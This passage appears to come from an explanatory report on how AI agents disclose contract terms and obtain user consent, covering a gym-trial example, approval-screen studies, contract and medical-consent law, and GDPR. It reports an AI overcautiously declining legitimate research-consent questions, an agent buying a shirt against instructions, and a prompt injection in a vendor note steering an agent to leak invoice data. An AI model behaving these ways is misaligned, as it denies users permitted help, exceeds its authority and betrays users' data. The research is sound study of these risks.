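According to the brief, courts probably would not impose this duty under existing agency law, because users don't control developers directly. It recommends that Congress pass a statute that would start with fields such as health care and finance. A Senate discussion draft, the AI AGENT Act, would also prohibit agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense.

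A duty of loyalty also has problems. "Best interests" is vague when one user wants the cheapest gym and another wants the closest. Commissions may also pay for agents that users would otherwise have to buy. And the duty would be hard to enforce. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that private lawsuits would not be enough, because users usually can't see this kind of steering and each loses little money. But the objection to disclosure is persuasive, because users can't correct for a bias of unknown size. A developer that takes commissions could at least ignore them when ranking options and have the agent name the best option that pays none.

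### The disclosure for the gym

Suppose that the user asks for the trial on 1 June and the agent has no commission to disclose. The gym's terms don't make clear whether a member who cancels during the trial still owes the fees. The agent could write:

> Elm Street Gym's free trial comes with a 12-month membership. You would pay $64 on 15 June and $39 a month after that, at least $493 in total. I couldn't confirm that cancelling during the trial avoids these charges. You would also give up injury claims against the gym, and other disputes would go to a private arbitrator instead of court. I haven't signed you up, and I can look for a trial without a membership.

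The 76-word message starts with the gym's name and the membership because the user asked for something free, and the membership is the biggest departure from that request. It includes the total so the user doesn't have to work it out, and the date so the user knows the deadline. It doesn't need to list the $25 joining fee separately because $64 is the amount that will appear on the card statement.

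The agent should say that it is unsure about the cancellation terms, because they determine whether the user can try the gym without paying. It should try to resolve the doubt by asking the gym, not by guessing. It should keep the waiver in the disclosure because an injury could cost the user far more than the membership. The case for including arbitration is the weakest, but the contract lasts a year, so the agent should mention it briefly.

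The last sentence corrects a likely misunderstanding, because a user who wrote "sign me up" may assume the agent has already signed them up. It also offers an alternative.

The message doesn't mention the user's name, email address and card details because any paid sign-up requires them, but it would have to mention a health questionnaire. The agent can explain renewal after the first year in a reminder nearer the time, although "at least" indicates that the payments may continue. The agent doesn't need to say that it is an AI to someone who opened it on purpose. If the gym did pay the developer $20, the message should include that, and the agent could make room by shortening the sentence about arbitration. A link to the full terms can follow for the one or two users in a thousand who would open it.

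## How to ask, and what counts as a yes

A user who reads a full account of the gym's terms may reply "great, thanks", which could mean that they approve the membership or that they are thanking the agent for the information. The agent can prevent most such confusion by asking in a fixed order, so that the reply can mean only one thing.

### The order of the exchange

1. *Restate the request* in the user's own words. A $493 total stands out next to "free trial".
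2. *Show the exact action*: which form the agent will submit, to which business, in whose name and with which card.
3. *State the consequence*: what the user will owe, and what rights they will lose.
4. *Ask one question* that the user can answer with yes or no.
5. *Wait* for the answer, however long it takes.
6. *Read the answer*, and act only if it says yes to that question.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recommend restating the request, showing the exact action and stating its consequence. They add that users must be able to check each claim against the evidence. They also want separate software to supply the details of the action, because an agent's own description may be wrong. In the gym example, that software would copy the price, card and form from the checkout page.

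The agent should ask just before the last click, because the price and terms are then as final as they will get. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that most agents run a task from start to finish and then let the user inspect the result. That works for a draft email, but a user joining a gym would already have a contract by then. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in the same study preferred checks during the task.

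The user also needs a real alternative to saying yes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approve, reject and modify buttons. A "no" to the gym could mean no to this membership or no to any gym. Salerno and colleagues advise designers to let users refuse one action without refusing the whole approach. A button marked "Look for another trial" would let the user turn down this membership and continue the search.

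### Which replies count

"Yes", "go ahead" or a press of a clearly labelled button counts if it comes from the user and answers the question the agent just asked. A thumbs-up counts if the user attaches it to that question. Other replies need more care:

- *Silence*: the user may be asleep. Contract law rarely treats silence as acceptance, and passivity is not consent under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as Machuletz and Böhme (2020), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, explain. The agent should pause, even if the offer expires.
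- *A yes to a different question*: suppose the agent describes the membership and then asks whether to put the gym's opening hours in the calendar. "Sounds good" approves the calendar entry.
- *An earlier yes to a cheaper version*: a user who approved $39 a month has not approved $45.
- *A conditional yes*: "yes, if I can cancel in the first month" approves a contract the gym may not offer. The agent has to find out and ask again.
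- *A reply from someone else*: a partner's "do it!" in a family group chat is advice, unless the user has authorized the partner to decide.
- *Text on a web page*: a page that states "the user has already agreed" proves nothing, and may be an attempt to manipulate the agent. Approval has to arrive through a channel that only the user controls.
- *"Whatever you think is best"*: this arguably gives the agent authority, if the user has read the terms. It is good enough for a water filter, but for a year's contract the agent should ask for a decision.

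If the reply is unclear, the agent can ask a narrower question, such as "Do you want the 12-month membership, yes or no?" After two unclear replies it should stop, because a third request starts to look like pressure.

### What people notice on an approval screen

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen matters. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each 12 requests from an agent to approve or deny. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note led the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asked to send to the auditor. The recipient was allowed and the file name looked ordinary, so the request seemed fine to anyone who didn't know where the file's contents came from.

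Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The same details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
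| The same facts as the full log, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The evidence that organizing those facts helped is weaker. After statistical adjustment, people using the consequence screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people using the log, but the 95 percent credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, so general reluctance may explain part of the difference. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each screen.

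The consequence screen is still the better choice for a purchase, since people decided faster with it than with the log and understood at least as much. It showed them what would happen and let them judge whether that was a violation. The researchers also tried letting the software behind the screen block actions automatically. For one agent, this cut the share of malicious runs with an unauthorized action from 43.3 to 5.0 percent, while the number of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120.

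### Why repeated requests lose force

The volunteers had reason to stay alert because half the requests were bad, whereas users of real agents mostly see harmless ones. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

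In a more worrying experiment from the same article, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The early and late figures come from different people, and fast clickers may reach 50 prompts sooner, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic was also promoting an automated reviewer that blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and the testers were not protecting their own code. But Hossain's volunteers refused 45 percent of unsafe requests even with the barest screen. A plausible reason the testers did so much worse is that bad requests were rare in their sessions.

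People were accepting consent dialogs without reading them long before AI agents existed. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People accepted a version more blindly the more it looked like a software licence agreement. If an agent asks for approval of a year-long contract in the same small box it uses to ask about opening a file, users may approve the contract just as blindly.

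Users may not notice that their attention has slipped. Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control under all three permission designs, even though they had approved overreach. Other users get tired of the prompts and switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

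### Three ways to keep a request meaningful

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. Coding agents can run inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage they can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. A shopping agent can't charge a card inside a sandbox, but it can search for and compare products without asking.

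Asking users less often has drawbacks. An "always allow" button applies the user's approval to later actions they haven't seen, and standing rules have the weaknesses that Yan found. If another model decides which actions need approval, users may have little or no control over its decisions. Michael and Roesner (2026) identify this problem in commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*.

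An agent can also group several actions into one request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. People probably read plans more closely, though they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. Grouping works well for a basket of groceries with one total but badly for a gym membership. A user who approves a "get fit" plan with running shoes, a water bottle and a membership may overlook the one item that lasts a year. The agent may also write the plan before it has seen the gym's terms.

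For rare, serious actions, the agent can make approval harder. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, suggests authentication instead of a yes/no prompt for highly sensitive decisions. A fingerprint is good evidence of who approved a purchase, but it doesn't show that they understood it. Giving one may also become a reflex if every purchase requires it, as ChatGPT Wallet's security check could. Typing "493" would take the user a few seconds and at least make them look at the number.

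### Checking that the user understood

"Do you understand?" is a poor test of understanding. Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, gave 275 Romanian adults a description of a minor medical procedure and eight questions about it. Their confidence correlated only moderately with their scores (0.35, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and people who were willing to sign did not score significantly better than people who weren't. In *Broad consent in the emergency department*, 95.1 percent of patients reported that they understood a consent form in general, but for its individual parts, between 9.8 and 16.4 percent gave answers that didn't match what they had signed, mostly because they left out something they had agreed to.

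Asking "Any questions?" is little better, because a user who missed the 12-month term has no reason to ask about it. Yet most of the research staff surveyed in *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* checked understanding this way.

Doctors have a better method, called teach-back, in which they ask the patient to explain the procedure in their own words, correct any mistakes and check again. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, recommend opening with a line such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly", which presents any misunderstanding as the doctor's fault and spares the patient embarrassment.

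The best trial of asking patients to repeat information back found a small benefit. Fink and colleagues (2010), in *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back*, randomly assigned 575 surgical patients at seven US veterans' hospitals to a computer-based consent process with or without this step. Patients who repeated the information back scored 71.4 percent on a comprehension test, against 68.2 percent for the others, and their consent conversations took 2.6 minutes longer.

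At $30 an hour, 2.6 minutes of the user's time costs $1.30. That is too much for an $18 water filter that the user can return, but reasonable for a $493 gym contract with a liability waiver. An agent can do most of the checking with one question about the terms most likely to surprise the user: "To check that I explained this properly, what will it cost you, and for how long?" If the user answers "nothing, it's a trial", the agent learns of the misunderstanding before the gym charges the card.

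Some users will find this patronizing, so the agent should save it for long contracts, serious waivers and replies that suggest confusion. A user may refuse the question, much as a patient may decline to hear about risks, but a wrong answer should stop the sign-up until the agent has cleared up the misunderstanding. A developer can make an agent ask whenever it should, which is harder to ensure with doctors. Seely and colleagues describe a study in which medical residents thought they used teach-back 60 percent of the time but used it 2.5 percent of the time.

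### Pressure

A user can fully understand a deal and still agree to it only under pressure. Jenkins and colleagues define coercion as restricting someone's acceptable alternatives, manipulation as covertly undermining how they decide, and persuasion as openly appealing to their judgment. An agent may persuade by giving the user a reason they can check, such as "The gym across the street has a trial with no contract."

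Machuletz and Böhme showed 150 computer science students in Austria and Germany a flight-search site with a cookie dialog. When the dialog offered three purposes and a highlighted "select all" button, 54 percent of students accepted all three, compared with 23 percent without the button. Students shown the button also remembered their choice less accurately, and regretted it more once the researchers told them what they had accepted. Of all the students who accepted at least one purpose, only 32 percent knew they could have refused everything.

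The option to refuse should therefore be on the same screen as the option to agree, and just as easy to choose. *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2024) reports early results from a field experiment with a browser extension, in which hiding options behind an extra click was the most effective trick for getting people to accept cookies.

Some deadlines are real, such as a hotel's offer that ends at midnight. The agent should mention the deadline and where it comes from, and never add a countdown of its own. If the user doesn't answer in time, the agent should let the offer expire.

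Flattery is harder to rule out because developers want their agents to be pleasant, but an agent can be friendly without praising a decision the user hasn't made yet. Jenkins and colleagues warn that models may pick up manipulative tactics from human writing without being instructed to use them. Reminding users that they can refuse also helps. In Böhme and Köpsell's experiment, polite requests and button text that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to accept. That is a good reason to keep such wording if the aim is valid consent, though a sales team might remove it for the same reason.

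### Children and people in distress

In most US states, a minor can cancel most contracts, so a 15-year-old's yes is of little use to a gym. When a child types to an agent on a parent's account, the parent is still the agent's principal. If the messages suggest that a child is typing, the agent should require the account holder to authenticate before it buys anything.

Distress doesn't by itself remove a person's capacity to decide. Jake Moffatt booked a flight on the day his grandmother died, and an agent that refused to sell him a ticket would have made things worse. With a distressed user, an agent should favour refundable options, keep its message short and put off whatever can wait. If the user seems drunk, contradicts themselves or can't describe what they are buying, the agent should not close the deal but offer to return to it later.

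Jenkins and colleagues note that children, older adults and people with little digital experience need different explanations. An agent should therefore adapt its wording, without assuming that an older user can't decide.

### When nothing is on a screen

A voice assistant can't show the price beside a button. The 76-word gym disclosure would take about 30 seconds to say aloud, and the user can't reread the beginning. The agent should give the price and contract length, pause, cover the waiver and arbitration, and then repeat the total in the question: "Do you want to join for 12 months, for at least $493?"

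A "yes" before the agent has finished listing the terms doesn't count, and "mm-hm" may only mean that the user is listening. The voice might belong to a child, a visitor or the television. For a small repeat order, a recognized voice and a clear yes are probably enough. For a gym contract, the agent should send the terms to the user's phone and get approval there. Some users can't read a screen or don't have one with them, so the agent also needs a way to get consent by voice. In that case, it should ask for a PIN to confirm who is speaking and have the user explain the terms back to check that they understood.

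### The gym dialogue, done well and badly

A good request to the gym user would put the disclosure into the six-step order:

> You asked for "the free trial at the gym near my office". Elm Street Gym offers that trial only with a 12-month membership. If you say yes, I'll submit the membership form in your name, with your Visa card ending in 4417. You would pay $64 on 15 June and $39 a month after that, at least $493 in total. I couldn't confirm that cancelling during the trial avoids these charges. You would also give up injury claims against the gym, and other disputes would go to a private arbitrator. Do you want me to sign you up for the 12-month membership on these terms? I won't do anything until you answer.

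Next, the agent shows three buttons of equal size, labeled "Join for at least $493", "Don't join" and "Look for another trial". If the user chooses to join, the agent asks them to say what the membership will cost and how long it lasts. "About $500 over a year" is a good enough answer. The agent then checks that the gym's page still shows the same terms and submits the form once.

A defective request might read:

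> Great choice! You're clearly serious about your health. Your free trial at Elm Street Gym is ready, but the offer ends in 60 seconds. Standard terms apply. I'll sign you up and add the opening hours to your calendar unless you tell me not to. Sound good?

| Defect | Effect on the user's consent |
|---|---|
| It mentions a free trial but not the $493 | The user has approved only a trial, so the agent has no actual authority to accept the membership |
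| "Standard terms apply" | The user can't give informed consent to a waiver and an arbitration clause they haven't heard about |
| Praise | It seldom invalidates a yes by itself, but it makes the yes weaker evidence of a considered decision |
| The 60-second limit | If the agent invented it, the user agreed partly because of a false statement; if it is real, the user still had no time to read the terms |
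| "Unless you tell me not to" | If the user doesn't reply, the agent has no permission |
| Two actions in one question | "Sounds good" may approve only the calendar entry |

If the user's own agent sent this message, the gym may still be able to enforce the membership. If the gym's sales agent sent it, the defects would make it hard for the gym to prove that the customer agreed to a year's membership, and charging the card would probably violate ROSCA.

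## Waivers, medical consent and data consent

When a user presses a button marked "Join for at least $493", that is good evidence that they agreed to the price. It is weaker evidence that they meant to give up the right to sue over an injury. For some agreements the law asks for more than a click, and it can add several things at once:

- *A knowing and voluntary standard*: a court looks at what the person understood and whether anyone pressured them. US courts apply this standard to releases of discrimination claims.
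- *A waiting period*: American employees aged 40 or over get at least 21 days to consider a release of age-discrimination claims.
- *A written form*: the Federal Arbitration Act covers only written arbitration agreements, though it doesn't require a signature.
- *A witness*: most US states require two witnesses for an ordinary will.
- *The person's own act*: nobody can swear an affidavit on someone else's behalf, and almost everywhere couples must attend their own wedding.

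UETA treats a program's click as the user's act, but it excludes wills. The legal scholar Lon Fuller's *Consideration and Form* (1941) gives the classic explanation of formalities like those required for wills. They provide evidence of the agreement and make people pause before they commit themselves. An agent can easily provide the evidence by signing a form and recording the time. But the formality also has to make the user pause, so an agent that completes it for the user may comply with the rule while defeating its purpose.

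### Giving up the right to sue

A liability release ends a claim before it arises, an arbitration clause only moves it out of court, and a jury waiver keeps it in court but has a judge decide it without a jury. US courts do not scrutinize these terms in proportion to how much the user loses.

Most states enforce a clearly worded release of ordinary negligence in recreational contracts, though many won't apply it to gross negligence. New York voids such releases for gyms and similar places that charge a fee. In the UK, a business can't exclude liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence.

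Jury waivers can face a stricter test. Federal courts require them to be knowing and voluntary, and the highest courts of California and Georgia have refused to enforce waivers signed before a dispute arose. People who agree to arbitration also give up a jury trial, but an arbitration clause can bind someone who never read it, because the Federal Arbitration Act bars states from treating arbitration agreements worse than other contracts.

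A state can't single out arbitration for stricter rules when one person signs for another. Kentucky's highest court had ruled that relatives holding a power of attorney couldn't agree to arbitration for nursing-home residents unless the document expressly let them give up the right to go to court. In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), the US Supreme Court rejected that rule because it applied specifically to arbitration. Courts can still decide under ordinary agency law whether the permission was broad enough. A power of attorney over all of someone's legal affairs may well be broad enough, but telling an AI agent to "sign me up for the free trial" gives much narrower permission.

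Courts can be more protective when someone signs away another person's injury claim. In *Hojnowski v. Vans Skate Park* (2006), a parent signed a skate park's form for a 12-year-old who was later hurt. New Jersey's Supreme Court enforced the arbitration clause but not the release. It rejected the release to protect children, so the case doesn't settle what an adult can delegate. Still, an agent should sign a release only after the user has learned which claims it covers and expressly permitted the agent to sign it.

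An agent might also accept only part of a contract. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a protocol in which an agent must respond to every clause but may dispute some, and the other side then blocks only the functions that the disputed clauses govern. This suits an online service whose data-sharing feature can be switched off separately. It suits a gym less well, because the waiver covers everything a member does there and the gym can refuse the membership. But an agent can ask the gym to remove the waiver and check whether the arbitration clause lets new members opt out, as many US consumer contracts do for about the first 30 days.

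### Releasing claims against an employer

Severance agreements have the most detailed rules. An employer offers a departing worker money in exchange for a release of any claims over the job. According to the EEOC's *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*, guidance from the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, the release must be knowing and voluntary. The worker must also receive something they were not already owed, and the release can't cover future claims.

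For most kinds of discrimination claims, courts generally judge a waiver by all the circumstances, including the worker's education, the time they had to decide, whether they consulted a lawyer and whether they could negotiate. In one case, a worker with a high-school education signed a release of "any and all claims". The court found the wording clear but refused to enforce it against his discrimination claims, because it never mentioned discrimination and he could reasonably have thought it covered only his departure. In another case, the court upheld a release signed by a college graduate who had studied contracts, had a lawyer and received $100,000.

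A release of age claims must also meet fixed minimum requirements. The employer must write it in language the employees can understand, name the Age Discrimination in Employment Act in it, and advise them in writing to consult a lawyer. Employees get 21 days to consider the final offer, and a material change restarts the period. FindLaw's *EEOC Clarifies Rules On Age Discrimination Waivers* gives the period for exit incentive programs as 45 days. After signing, the employee has 7 days to revoke, and neither side can waive this period. The EEOC explains in a letter that the two periods run one after the other. An employee may sometimes sign early, which starts the 7 days sooner. An employee who gets a final offer on 1 June can take until 22 June to sign and, if they sign that day, until 29 June to revoke.

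Courts apply these requirements strictly. One release failed because it stated that the employee had had time to consult a lawyer but never advised him to do so. In another case, an employee asked whether an exception in the release let him sue over age discrimination. The company replied that "the wording is as intended" and suggested that he ask his own lawyer. The court held the release unenforceable because it was not written to be understood. An employer can't fix a defective release with a later letter, so a clear summary from the employee's AI agent is unlikely to make it valid.

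The agent can put the deadlines in the calendar, compare the offer with the pay already owed and list questions for a lawyer. It should not sign, because the standard concerns what the employee knew and chose, and signing on the first day would give up three weeks of protection. It also should not reassure a worried user that they can sign now and plead hardship later. The EEOC describes a case in which a woman raising her grandchildren felt she had no choice but to sign, and the court did not count her financial problems as duress.

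| Waiver | Permission the agent would need | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration clause | Approval of a deal whose summary mentioned the clause, or a mandate that accepts such clauses | Proceed with that permission |
| Jury waiver | Approval of this waiver, after an explanation of what a jury would have decided | Obtain the user's own signature; for a large loan or a business contract, suggest a lawyer |
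| Liability release | Express approval of this release | Obtain the user's own signature |
| Release of employment claims | No mandate should be enough | Stop, refer the user to a lawyer and leave the signature to the user |

### Whether a model can take medical consent

A patient's AI agent should never tick "I consent" on a hospital's website. A surgeon can't reliably tell from the tick what the patient wants, and might operate without consent by relying on it. A person can appoint someone to make medical decisions under a health care power of attorney, but this normally takes effect only when the patient can't decide, and a program can't be appointed.

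It is harder to decide whether a hospital may use a language model to inform patients. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) imagine a woman named Jane who wants her fallopian tubes tied. She has already discussed contraception with her doctor. In the weeks before surgery, she asks an app her questions, and it sends a transcript to her and the doctor. On the day of surgery, the doctor briefly confirms the information and her consent.

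Allen and colleagues argue for the app by comparing it with the junior doctors who often obtain consent now. They cite a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90 percent of whom had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. Among Irish surgical interns, 73.3 percent had never been supervised while obtaining consent. Patients often have the consent conversation on the morning of surgery, when it is late to change their minds. An app allows more time and leaves a full record. Allen and colleagues conclude that a model would probably do better than a junior doctor wherever it is acceptable to delegate consent to one, and that doctors might eventually have a duty to use it.

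Not every jurisdiction lets doctors delegate the task of informing patients. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Shinal v. Toms* (2017) that a surgeon must inform the patient personally rather than leave this to a physician assistant. The UK's General Medical Council allows delegation if the delegate is trained, knows the procedure and refers questions back when necessary. The treating doctor stays responsible. Allen and colleagues accept that a model can't assess its own competence or answer for its mistakes as a junior doctor can. They want doctors to check its work and developers to share liability for its errors.

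The paper's sample conversation is less reassuring than its argument. The app's list of risks leaves out pain, and Jane later complains about this. She also writes that she is unsure about the operation but doesn't want to upset her partner. The app replies that the decision is hers and suggests talking to her partner, her doctor or a counsellor. A careful doctor would want to ask her in private whether her partner was pressuring her to be sterilized, but the transcript can only prompt that question if the doctor reads it.

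*Augmenting research consent*, which considers models in clinical research, points out that they may miss non-verbal signs of confusion or hesitation, which a transcript can't capture. It adds that a drug company could design a model to steer people into its trial. A patient's trust in a doctor is also partly trust in a person who will be in the operating theatre, which an app can't offer.

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, argue that consulting a model doesn't make a patient less autonomous, because people rarely make serious decisions alone. A house buyer, for example, consults relatives, websites and a lawyer. Patients may also ask a model questions they think too trivial for a doctor. In their design, a doctor first discusses the patient's goals, the model then explains and answers questions, and a report flags anything the patient seems not to have understood.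 The doctor discusses those points and obtains the final consent.

*Accountability for large language models in health care* disputes this idea of support because the order and emphasis of an explanation influence what a patient decides, and a confident tone makes it hard to tell whether the explanation is accurate or only sounds authoritative. The paper recommends telling patients that AI is shaping the information and naming someone responsible for the effects. The objection holds even if the doctor speaks to the patient last, because the patient may have decided by then. But explanations from junior doctors and in printed leaflets also have an order and an emphasis, and with an app the hospital can at least inspect the wording.

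### What the medical trials found

The trials offer more evidence about how patients feel than about what they understand. Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, studied 36 German patients awaiting hip replacements. The first 12 asked a doctor their questions. For the next 12, the doctor typed the questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers. The doctor did the same for the last 12, but ChatGPT drew on the hospital's own information document.

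The first group asked 20 questions, the second 39 and the third 52. Doctors found false or misleading content in 38 percent of plain ChatGPT's answers and 10 percent of the answers based on the document, and corrected the errors before the session ended. Patients in the third group felt better informed than those in the second. Most patients in every group preferred a human with less accurate information to a more accurate AI on its own. The groups were small and not randomized. They also came one after another, so the doctors may have become better at encouraging questions. The study used GPT-4o in 2024, and its error rates are probably higher than those of current models.

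A 2025 randomized pilot, *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, tested ChatGPT with knee-replacement patients. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* that, after the consent process, the ChatGPT group averaged 10.5 on a 21-point anxiety scale, compared with 12.8 for usual care, and rated their preparation at 4.22, compared with 3.43. However, the pilot counted only patients who had the surgery and completed every measure. Excluding those who declined surgery is awkward in a study of consent, since good information should lead some patients to refuse.

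Dababneh and colleagues found two trials on patients' understanding, from 2023 and 2024. In one, patients who questioned GPT-3 about a heart-imaging procedure understood its risks significantly better than patients informed by a doctor, and were about equally satisfied. In the other, men considering a vasectomy talked to ChatGPT before their appointment. Doctors then rated their understanding at 8.8, compared with 6.7 for the others, and the appointments took 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6. The doctors' ratings may be a poor guide to what patients know. The review covered 33 studies, but only five had an AI take part in the consent process itself. Dababneh and colleagues want a clinician to supervise the final conversation.

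Better presentation alone may do little to improve understanding. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, a 2026 randomized trial, 87.3 percent of people who read a text-only consent form scored at least 5 out of 7 on a comprehension test. Among people who were also given one of three videos, between 83.9 and 87.2 percent did. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) reviews studies in which models simplified consent forms. GPT-4 cut the median reading level of forms from 15 US medical centres from grade 13.9 to grade 8.9, but none of the studies showed that patients understood more. In a Korean study of liver surgery, reviewers thought the simplified descriptions of risk were worse.

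A model can also be so cautious that it withholds information people need. *RESPECT* (Giorgi, Ryan and Kim, 2026) describes an assistant for people considering a research study. It declined 97 percent of the questions it should not have answered, such as misleading or ethically inappropriate ones, but answered only 69 percent of the legitimate ones. GPT-4, given the consent document directly, declined 90 percent of the first group and answered 100 percent of the second. The assistant also avoided stating exactly how much participants would be paid. No prospective participants have tested it yet.

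The public is fairly willing to call AI-assisted consent valid but much less likely to be satisfied with it. In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) showed 376 UK adults the same conversation about gallbladder surgery, attributed to the surgeon, a junior doctor or an app. For the app, 88 percent agreed at least somewhat that the patient had given valid consent, compared with 96 percent for the junior doctor and 98 percent for the surgeon. But only 60 percent would have been satisfied with the app, compared with 93 and 97 percent for the humans. Since the words were identical, participants rated the app lower because of who was speaking, even though its patient had two weeks to use it and the others had ten minutes on the morning of surgery.

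A hospital's model can therefore explain a procedure, answer questions and flag doubts, but the patient should give consent to a clinician who has read the flags. The patient's own agent can prepare questions and book the appointment. If a user describes urgent symptoms or asks which treatment to choose, the agent should stop and refer them to a professional.

### Consent to the use of personal data

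Under the GDPR, consent to the use of personal data has to meet five conditions:

- *Freely given*: the person can refuse without suffering for it. A business generally shouldn't make a service depend on consent to data uses that the service doesn't need.
- *Specific*: the person agrees to a particular purpose, separately from other purposes.
- *Informed*: they know who will use the data and why.
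- *Unambiguous*: they make a statement or do something that clearly signals agreement. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not enough.
- *As easy to withdraw as to give*.

Under the GDPR, a business that relies on consent to use health data or other sensitive data needs *explicit* consent. Many ordinary uses of data don't depend on consent. For example, a shop can use an address to deliver a parcel because it needs the address to perform the contract, so an agent that enters the address is not giving GDPR consent for its user.

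Suppose a user asks an agent to find a train to Lyon, and the agent clicks "Accept all" on a cookie banner to reach the timetable. Although the click is a clear action, the GDPR requires an indication of the person's own wishes, and the user only asked for a train. They didn't know about the advertising companies on the banner and never agreed to any purpose for using their data. They will also find it hard to withdraw consent they don't know was given, especially if the agent gave it in a browser on a remote server.

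A standing instruction helps only a little. The GDPR's preamble mentions choosing technical settings as a possible way to consent. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, has accepted that browser settings could work if they cover each purpose separately and name the companies involved. But a user who tells an agent to "accept cookies everywhere" can't know which companies those will be. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring websites to accept choices that a browser sends automatically, which would help agents pass on a user's refusals as well as consent.

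Refusing optional cookies requires no consent, so an agent should reject them all unless the user has chosen otherwise for that site and purpose. If a cookie banner has no way to refuse, the agent can look elsewhere for the information it needs or ask the user.

Sharing data through an agent creates problems that a consent banner doesn't. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another, leaving the first restaurant with the address. If the user withdraws consent halfway through a task, a second agent may carry on without being notified, and other companies may already have stored the data. An agent can limit the damage by withholding personal details until a booking is available.

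The user should personally approve any disclosure of health data. The agent should first show the exact facts it would send, the recipient and the purpose, and the approval should cover only that disclosure. The agent should not fill gaps in a medical form with guesses or inferences. Jenkins and colleagues point out, for example, that an agent may learn about someone's physical state just because they turned down a suggested run, and the agent should leave such an inference off the form. If an insurer asks for complete medical records after an accident, the agent should suggest that the user speak to a lawyer before releasing anything.

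### The gym's waiver and arbitration clause

The request to the gym user mentioned arbitration, so pressing "Join for at least $493" approves that clause along with the price. The agent doesn't need a separate signature for it. The agent should look for an arbitration opt-out in the terms and offer to send the notice if there is one.

For the waiver, the agent should also show the user the gym's own wording and let them sign it on their own phone before it submits the form. If the gym uses a single box for all its terms, the user should tick that box. This makes the release easier for the gym to enforce against the user, but leaving the signature defective on purpose would mislead the gym, and the user couldn't count on a court to find the defect after an injury.

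The agent should mention that the release may not be enforceable where the user lives, without promising that it isn't. In New York, for example, the ban applies to gyms that receive a fee, so the gym could argue that the waiver still covers an injury during the free trial. Paying a lawyer to resolve that would probably cost more than the membership. If the user has a bad knee, the agent may help most by offering to look for a gym that doesn't require a waiver.

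## What the consent record must contain

Suppose the gym user joins on 1 June and tells their bank in September that they only ever asked for a free trial. The agent's provider now has to show what happened to people who weren't there. A *consent record* is the stored evidence of what the agent disclosed and asked, how the user answered, and what the agent then did. To settle a dispute like this one, it has to prove seven things:

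- who gave permission
- which agent received it
- what the task was, and its limits
- what the user saw
- what the agent asked and what the user answered
- what the agent did
- that nobody has altered the record since

### Three accurate logs and no answer

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, and the user disputes the charge. The shop's log shows that the order came through the user's account, the agent provider's log shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's log shows the charge. All three logs can be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

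Part of the cause is how websites give software access to an account. Under OAuth, the usual method, the user approves an app once and the app receives an access token, which works like a key. The app can still use a token that the user approved weeks ago to make a purchase. The shop receives the valid token but not the user's instruction not to buy, which stays with the agent's provider.

The provider's log is good evidence for the user against the provider, but much weaker evidence against the shop, which couldn't see the instruction. The bank also can't tell whether the log is complete, or whether someone wrote it after the complaint.

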